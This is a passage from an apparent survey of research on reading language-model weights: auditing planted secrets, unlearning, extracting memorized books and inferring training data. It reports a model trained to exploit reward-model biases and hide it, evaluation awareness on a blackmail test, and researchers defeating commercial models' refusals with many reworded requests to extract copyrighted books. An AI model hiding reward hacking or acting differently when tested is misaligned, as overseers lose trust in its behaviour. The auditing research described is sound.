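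Goel and colleagues' high scores are compatible with these low ones because their adapter only had to name a topic, while the Reader had to recover any of a vast range of facts and habits. Like *Watch the Weights*, the Reader needs the parent model to compute the update it reads.

Chen and colleagues got more practical use from the Reader by using it to modify the original model. They gave it a description of the behaviour they wanted and used its gradients to choose which 0.5% of the weight rows to delete. One set of deletions raised the original model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%, and another lowered it to 55.4%. A reading method too unreliable for auditing may therefore still help someone make a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

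### Tools that describe activations in words

Instead of interpreting tokens or features, an auditor might prefer to ask what an activation contains. An Activation Oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer such questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens into a question and, at each placeholder, added an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

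h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from any source have comparable strength. The rest of the question might be "Is this a positive review?" Training used about a million examples, with answers drawn from the text that produced the activations. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the models with the three planted secrets, using prompts that asked for the secret outright. An oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method and 7% for the best black-box technique in the original experiment. For the instruction it scored 59%, a little above the earlier internal methods but far below prefilling. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box technique in two of the three settings.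 The comparison left out prefills in other languages, so the lead on the secret word may not be real. The oracles had trained on the original models' activations and then read those of the secret-keeping versions without comparing the two.

The oracles did worse on facts that nobody had hidden. Karvonen and colleagues taught several models six facts about each of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only a person's name and asked the oracle for one of the facts, such as the person's favourite food. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models themselves got more than 80% right when asked open-ended questions in the ordinary way. Running a model is still a much better way to get knowledge that it states freely.

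Activation Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, so a wrong answer looks as confident as a right one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation can contain enough information to reconstruct the text around it. An oracle could then answer from that text without revealing anything else about the model. The paper introduces a set of tests designed to resist this shortcut. The secret-word test already resists it, at least on direct prompts, because neither the question nor the refusal contains the word.

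A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of English in the middle in place of a list of features. One language model, V, turns an activation into a description, and another, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on ordinary text summaries. Without this initial training, some runs drifted into garbled text that R could decode but people couldn't read. The trained autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. They need no base model for comparison.

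Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method in a harder auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training text included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditing agent had to find not only the target's odd habits but also that they exploited known errors in reward models.

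Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could win without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. For this secret, though, searching the pretraining text directly worked better than any tool for reading the model. Agents that could search it found the invented study almost at once, and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing.

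It is hard to say how much of the success came from decoding activations. V began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that training drew out what the target had learned. That makes the method partly a way of retraining a copy of the model until it outputs this information. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the target's layers mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

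The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. The computation required is another limit. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and describing each activation after training takes about 500 tokens.

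### Facts that unlearning was meant to remove

Unlearning raises the same question about a different kind of secret. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model can filter it from the training data, or train on it and apply unlearning afterwards. If the unlearning only stops the model from stating a fact that remains in its weights, the developer has unintentionally trained the model to keep a secret.

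Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. Asking the model about a fact can't distinguish the two, because the reply is the same either way, and retraining it on that fact may simply teach it again. So they retrained the model on some of the unlearned facts, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. If the others came back, they must have been in the weights all along. With the unlearning methods of the time, most of the lost knowledge came back. The attack doesn't require a copy of the model from before unlearning, but the attacker does need some of the facts.

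*Watch the Weights* compares a model's weights before and after unlearning. The strongest directions of the change correspond to the subject the developer wanted to remove. By monitoring those directions, the method detected when a model was dealing with an erased topic, with up to 95.42% accuracy. Pushing the activations along them even recovered some of the "unlearned" information. An attempt to remove a topic can therefore reveal what it was. The method also requires the earlier version of the model, so a developer can prevent its use by publishing only the later one.

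These tests can show that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded, because if one attack doesn't recover a fact, another still might.

### Whether planted secrets resemble real ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. A researcher typically plants one by fine-tuning a finished model on a small set of examples about a single subject. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed how much this kind of training reveals in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts. For each pair of models, they averaged the difference in activations over the texts at each of the first five tokens.

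The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens closest to the average difference included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added the difference back into the model at greater strength and asked for a joke about a barista, the model started to write a cake recipe. An auditing agent with these readings was more than 30 times as successful at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only chat with the models. Six of the 33 models were secret-word models.

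Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can learn the same push towards cakes on every input. Commercial training covers many subjects in many stages and may leave no such push. The method also requires the original model.

Researchers have responded to this objection by making the secrets harder to find. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, most of the bias disappeared, although some models learned the planted material less well. The experiment with three secrets had already used about ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related conversation. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, with ordinary chat making up half the data. Auditors who read the activation differences, either with an oracle or with Minder and colleagues' method, still identified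 the subject of the bad advice on average, and did slightly better than auditors with black-box access. These results with diluted data weaken the objection. But the models still acquired one habit in one round of training, and a secret that arose gradually over a long training process could be spread more widely through the weights.

Released models offer some evidence about secrets that no auditor planted. *Watch the Weights* compared commercial chat models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families with their base models and found signs of what their developers had focused on, including marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports that DeepSeek-R1 withheld knowledge of politically sensitive subjects. Prefilling the model with a phrase such as "I know that" was enough to bring this knowledge out.

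With a real model, researchers usually have no known answer to compare their findings against, so they need another check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model recognised a test as a test without mentioning it. They found these signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. To check the finding, they rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like everyday requests, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven. But the method missed some awareness on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it detected less than the model had openly expressed.

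In one case the researchers could check the autoencoder's descriptions against the training data. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led the researchers to a fault in the training data, where somebody had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An outsider with the weights could have suspected the same thing but couldn't have confirmed it without the training data.

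## Recovering training data from released models

Many developers publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. An outsider might want to recover exact text from that data, such as a chapter of a novel that the model can reproduce. They might also want to know whether the data included a particular document they already have (membership), or what the training mixture contained, such as how much of it was news and how much was computer code.

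Work on these problems has relied mostly on sampling, probabilities and gradients, and much less on interpretability tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The weights still matter, because only someone who has them can get gradients and some of the probabilities.

### The probability of producing a passage

The usual test for exact text takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. In the simplest version the model always picks its most likely next token, so the test gives a single yes or no. In ordinary use, though, software picks tokens partly at random, and the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how likely the model is to produce the passage:

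q = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t₅₀)

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that assigns 90% probability to every correct token produces the whole passage only 0.5% of the time.

If one sample yields the passage with probability q, then n samples yield it at least once with probability

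1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

because each sample misses with probability 1 − q, and the passage fails to appear only if all n samples miss. With q = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that every sample misses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore about 63%.

Someone with the weights can compute q, the probability that the model outputs the passage, without drawing any samples. They run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities it gave to each correct token. Someone with black-box access has to sample repeatedly and count the hits. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an output with a probability of 1% at least once. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes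 about 100,000 samples.

Exact matching misses copies in which a word or two has changed. Counting these is hard even with the weights, since there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which builds several likely continuations in parallel and drops the least likely at each step. They then added up the probabilities of the close matches it found. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces the passage or a near-copy, and computing it takes about as much work as generating 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model with 13 billion weights gave the exact text a probability of 14%, and adding two near-copies raised the total to 36%. On Wikipedia passages, allowing near-copies raised the share that an OLMo model would produce at least once in a thousand tries from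 1.42% to 2.57%.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) computed q throughout 200 books for 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated online and that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of their sample at random and chose the other half to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

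The study slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a passage as extractable if q was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable 50-token continuation. The study took 394 days of GPU time but required no sampling or interpretability tools.

The model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but the rate varied greatly between books and between models. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

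| Model | Book | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

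At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter* and 49% for *The Alchemist*, but less than 2% for most of the 200 books. Such uneven memorization is compatible with a capacity of a few bits per parameter. Popularity doesn't fully explain the unevenness, since DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size covered only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Newer Llama models typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size, which suggests that developers' training choices affect memorization a good deal.

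Low coverage doesn't prove that a book is absent from the weights, because coverage depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts increased coverage of other books only a little.

This procedure uses at least half of a book as prompts to recover the other half, so it measures memorization but would be an impractical way to pirate a novel. To test whether a model could produce a whole book by itself, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time, with its own output as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they added the next chapter heading to continue. The output had a similarity score of 0.992 with the 304-page book, where 1 is a perfect match,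 and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case that most other books they tested would not match.

### Books from models whose weights are private

Extracting a famous book from a model doesn't require its weights. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books, seeing only the models' replies (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to try many altered versions of the request to get past the refusals.

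They counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order. These were the results of the best run on each model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
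| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel from July 2025, too recent for any of the models to have trained on it. The first step failed on all four models for that novel and for *The Duchess War*, an older and less famous book.

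The commercial models differ from the open ones in many ways, so comparing the two studies does not measure how much the weights help. But the obstacles Ahmed and colleagues met show what people without the weights lack. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which does not show whether the later chapters are in the weights. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and repeated refused requests after a delay, the model sometimes complied. They also had to limit the length of replies to avoid filters, and they could not use beam search. Someone with the weights faces no filters and can measure the probability of any passage, including one the model would almost never produce.

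### Memorized text and predictable text

A model can sometimes complete a passage that was not in its training data, as the capacity experiments by Morris and colleagues showed. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) raised this as an objection to using extraction as evidence that a model was trained on a text.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a test for memorization should include a comparison with unseen text. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of an OLMo model with 32 billion weights, and 5,000 similar passages from articles dated after the cutoff. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check which passages the model had been trained on. They generated text by always taking the model's most likely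 next token.

When tested on ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the unseen passages, so predictability could account for about 24% of the apparent memorization. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one unseen passage that the model completed had a near-copy in the training data. Exact matches of 50 tokens are therefore hard to explain except by memorization, while short matches are poor evidence of it.

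The way researchers prompt a model can also create false positives. A capable model asked to repeat a passage in its prompt will do so whether or not it trained on the passage. A less obvious case is a method that searches for a prompt that is shorter than a target sentence and makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2 13B. They then got the same model to produce a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after its training had ended. Producing the Gretzky line therefore does not show that the model had memorized it.

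Extracting a passage from a model does not prove that the model trained on the book containing it. In the 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* they could extract were famous quotations that appear all over the internet, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably memorized those lines from other sources. A long passage unique to the book is much better evidence that a copy of the book was in the training data.

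The 0.1% threshold was also cautious, as a comparison with unseen text shows. In Emily Henry's 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵ under the Llama models, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A passage with a probability far below 0.1% could therefore still be much more likely than the model's general skill at writing English would explain.

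In the later study, Cooper and colleagues used this gap. They paired each of four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author, and removed the newer books' quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They counted a passage of the older book as memorized if it was more probable than every passage left in the newer one. The probability thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

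No outsider could discover most of this by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ samples to appear with 95% confidence. At a thousand samples per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Even 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% counting near-copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that meets the threshold and that someone could also produce within a realistic number of attempts.

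The 68.5% figure is less certain than the 12.3% because each threshold depends on a single newer book and has no known error rate. But the result is robust. When the researchers raised the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000, 55.6% of the book still cleared it. This is the clearest case in which someone with the weights can learn more about the training text than any amount of questioning the model would reveal, and the method requires nothing more sophisticated than multiplying probabilities.

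### Testing whether a document was in the training set

Extracting a passage from a model establishes that the passage was in its training data. Most training text never comes out word for word, so researchers have looked for weaker evidence that a model trained on a document. Older tests measure how well the model predicts the document, on the theory that it should do better on text it has seen. A common refinement scores only the least likely tokens, and another subtracts the score of a reference model that did not train on the document. Other tests sample continuations from the model and count how many phrases they share with the real one.

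These tests leave the weights as they are. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train the model further instead, on the theory that a text it has already seen will be easier to bring back. Their Active Data Reconstruction Attack works as follows:

1. Give the model the start of a document and sample several continuations.
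2. Compare each continuation with the document's real ending and with endings from other documents. Reward it according to the closest match.
3. Adjust the weights by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and repeat.
4. Sample again from the altered model. The closer the new continuations come to the real ending, the more likely it is that the document was in the original training set.

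The endings from other documents are meant to stop the process from simply teaching the model the right answer. In a variant called ADRA+, the real ending counts for more when an older test suggests that the document was in the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the documents did not work as a substitute, because the test became worse at separating seen documents from unseen ones the longer the fine-tuning went on.

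Yin and colleagues report scores on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The last column gives the best of the tests based on the model's probabilities:

| Documents | ADRA+ | Sampling without further training | Best test using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Wikipedia articles, chosen to reduce differences in date | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| Scientific papers | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
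| Problems from a US mathematics competition | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| Olympiad mathematics problems, divided at random | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |

The high scores may partly reflect the age of the documents. Researchers often use documents from after a model's training cutoff as the ones it had not seen. Newer documents differ in topic and wording, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting anything about training. The unseen books, scientific papers and competition problems were all more recent than the ones the model had seen. ADRA+ scored 0.606 on the Wikipedia articles, where the researchers had tried to reduce this problem. Given one article from the training set and one from outside it, the test would identify the training article only about 61% of the time.

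Dates can't skew the results on the Olympiad problems, because the researchers divided the problems at random and trained the model on one part. ADRA+ did hardly better on these problems than the test that subtracts a reference model's score. Its lead was clearer when the researchers paraphrased the problems, at 0.685 against 0.601. It also needs no reference model, which can be hard to find. The results support Yin and colleagues' view that weights contain traces of training data that the usual tests miss, but the scores are too low to show that a particular document was in a model's training set.

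The test did much better at detecting distillation. Yin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on worked solutions written by a larger model, either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test had to separate the solutions the Qwen model had trained on from the other teacher's solutions to the same questions. It scored 0.984 when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and 0.852 when it was Gemini. Sampling without further training already scored 0.904 and 0.808, so most of the signal was available without changing the weights. The conditions were also favorable, because one teacher's solutions made up all of the student's fine-tuning data. Distillation would be harder to detect if a developer mixed those solutions with other material.

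Data from the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, may generally be easier to recover. Yin and colleagues cite *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models still memorize data during these stages. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction more for later-stage data than for pretraining text, which they attribute to models memorizing more strongly what they learn last.

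### Finding substitute training data

A competitor could reproduce a fine-tuned model without the original training documents by using any data that has the same effect on the model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of public text for such data, guided only by the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

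Training on a text x pushes the weights in some direction, u(x), which anyone with the weights can compute as the negative of the gradient. If ΔW is the weight difference between the two models, the method, called SELECT, looks for a set of texts B that makes this sum large:

Σ u(x) · ΔW, over all x in B

SELECT looks for texts that would together push the old model towards the new one. It repeats the calculation at several points on the straight line between the two models, because the gradients change along the way. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, probably because the top-scoring texts were too similar to one another. SELECT therefore adds texts one by one, taking account of those it has already chosen.

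In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, to classify texts. SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that the fine-tuned model had labelled. A new model trained on the chosen passages sorted news stories into four topics with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. On other tasks, the method closed less of the gap between random passages and real data. Accuracy at sorting factual articles into 14 categories was 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive was 64%, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data.

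SELECT also worked on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on web documents. For the larger model, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 2.30 with the chosen texts, 3.31 with random ones and 2.01 with the real data. But for the smaller model, a much simpler method, picking the texts with the highest likelihood, did almost as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61). The chosen texts were also hardly more similar to the originals than random texts were, so a good substitute need not reveal much about what the developer used. Results improved as the researchers added more of the real training data to the public collection. Someone who suspects that a developer used a public dataset might therefore be able to find parts of it this way.

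### Estimating the training mixture

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses similar gradients to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in a fine-tuning set. It also needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. People outside the developer usually don't have the versions saved during fine-tuning, so WARP makes stand-ins by adding part of the difference between the two sets of weights to the original weights.

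For each of 15 blends, WARP takes sample texts from every category and measures how strongly training on each would push the blend towards the fine-tuned model. Categories that made up more of the real training data should push harder. The simplest version converts the average push for each category directly into a proportion. A more accurate version trains a small network to make the conversion, using models the researchers fine-tuned on known mixtures.

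Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small, older language models, BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each on 40 different mixtures from each of four datasets and measured the average error in WARP's estimates of each category's share of the mixture. If the real proportions were 50%, 30% and 20%, and WARP estimated 45%, 33% and 22%, the errors would be 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which average 0.033. The best versions of WARP had an average error of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2. Guessing equal proportions gave an average error of 0.154 on both.

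The fairest comparison is with a simpler method that uses predictions instead of gradients, checking how much better the fine-tuned model predicts each sample text than the original model did. Its average errors were 0.063 on BERT and 0.141 on GPT-2. WARP's errors were lower on average. The simpler method still did better on four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, although the researchers had tuned its cut-off for accuracy. On GPT-2, with a dataset of ten categories, WARP's error of about 0.064 was only slightly below the 0.069 from guessing equal proportions.

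Surprisingly, the blended stand-ins worked better than real intermediate versions of the models, which gave errors of 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training follows a noisier path. The result is encouraging for outsiders, who rarely have the intermediate versions. But WARP also requires sample texts from the same source as the hidden training data, and an outsider may not know that source. The tests used categories within a single dataset, such as news topics or star ratings, and each fine-tuning set had only 5,000 examples. The method has not been tested on a large commercial model, which goes through several kinds of training on dozens of sources.

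## Language models that read raw weights

Researchers built each of the reading methods described so far for a particular purpose, such as finding a secret or estimating a training mixture. A general-purpose language model could replace many of them if it could take in another network's weights and explain what they do. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported on 2 November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks, and that it could also repair networks and write new ones. The four researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their experiments differed widely in the size of the network and in what Astra could use:

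| Task | Number of weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Name the language of a small transformer | 7.2 million | Python, without running the model | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | Weights as text and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
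| Write networks for three simple games | 20,000 | A description of each game | Beat a fully trained network at one game |
| Write a network for Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 runs of the network | Won most games against trained networks |
| Tell which of two models is sycophantic (too eager to agree with its user) | 270 million | Python, without running the models | Failed in all 4 attempts |
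| The same | 270 million | Python and the models' attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve a Qwen model's maths | 800 million | Python and 50 runs of the model | Test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve a Gemma model's maths | 270 million | Python and 50 runs of the model | Almost no change |

Honnibal (2026) objected in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the study presents two different abilities as one. The networks on which Astra worked from the raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights. For every language model, Astra wrote Python code as a human engineer would, and for the maths repair it also ran the model.

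Several results also rest on very few trials. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that three correct choices between two models would happen by chance one time in eight. When Astra named the transformers' languages, it chose from three candidates and reported only 48% to 62% confidence. Astra did better in the same experiment with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It multiplied weight matrices, a method human researchers had already published, to find the heads that copy earlier text. Its list exactly matched the heads identified by measurement in all three models.

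### Why a game network is easy to read

Each game network takes as input a 10 × 10 board with five channels, which the prompt labelled with roles such as agent, moving objects and obstacles. The first layer connects these 500 inputs to 32 hidden units, so it contains 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Each weight in this layer corresponds to a known cell and a known kind of object. If an object never appears in a cell during training, the corresponding weights stay close to their small starting values. The first layer is therefore almost a set of maps showing where each kind of object appears. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, the largest weights for the agent channel form a row along the bottom of the board.

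In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) computed these maps with three lines of Python and argued that a person could recognise at least three of the four games from them.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

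Smaller models look less capable when they are tested more times. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for three of the games from a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, after 46 to 65 minutes of computing each. Goworek and colleagues asked the same model 132 times, and it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% when given shuffled weights.

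To test whether Astra could read more than a map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. In the first, Whac-A-Mole, the player hits moles that pop up from nine holes. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier, less trained version of the network used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra did not identify "do nothing" as the action that hits a mole. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout well but called the game Frogger every time and never identified the ship as the source of the bullets.

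The third game was a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row. In one of three attempts, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" had strong weights but could not be movements, so they must fire shots. That inference went beyond the map, but it was the exception. An auditor would usually care more about what a network does than about where things are on its board.

### What the repairs involved

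The car controller had to reverse before jumping a ramp, and it had failed in all 256 recorded attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests. This is solid evidence that the edit worked, though it is only one edit to one network.

The maths repair drew more attention. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, reasons at length before answering, and its documentation warns that it can get stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the logs that Takehi and colleagues had released:

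1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained productive reasoning, and the other repeated itself.
2. It ran the texts through the model, averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the activations move when the model loops.
3. In the layers it edited, each hidden unit j adds a list of numbers wⱼ to the activations, scaled by how active the unit is. Astra replaced each chosen list with

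wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

With α = 1, this removes the part of wⱼ that pushes the model towards looping. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses that part and makes it five times as strong. It edited 64 units in each of two layers, changing 1,024 weights in each unit, for a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

After the edit, only 33% of answers reached the token limit. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and a score for following instructions rose from 21% to 62%. Editing along a random direction hardly helped. But the edit only let the Qwen model finish work it could already do, and Takehi and colleagues themselves say it added no ability. When Astra tried to improve a Gemma model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis that found a much smaller gain for the Qwen edit with other sampling settings.

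Barry then showed that most of Astra's search was unnecessary. It had spent about eight hours on trial and error, choosing which units to edit and by how much. Barry wrote this choice as a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which a solver minimises a quantity under linear constraints. If vⱼ is the amount of u to add to unit j's list, and h is the list of unit activations at some token, the program looks for the v with the smallest

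Σ |vⱼ|

such that v · h ≤ −δ at tokens inside a loop and |v · h| ≤ ε at productive ones. The first constraint pushes looping text away from u by at least δ, and the second limits the effect on ordinary reasoning to ε. No v met every constraint, so the program allowed violations at a penalty.

Solving it took about a minute. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. When Barry also replaced Astra's direction with one computed from the model's own looping outputs, the score was 47.8%. That version didn't need a language model to design the edit, though it still used the two layers Astra had picked.

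In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) classify the edit as a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a fixed direction. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real outputs, which is consistent with Barry's scores. Astra therefore made a useful research choice, but it found the direction by running the model and comparing activations, and could not have found it by looking at the weights.

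### Correct arithmetic and wrong pictures

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks whose layout reveals less. These were image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, trained on five sets of pictures. The prompt listed every weight but did not name the classes, and Opus had no tools.

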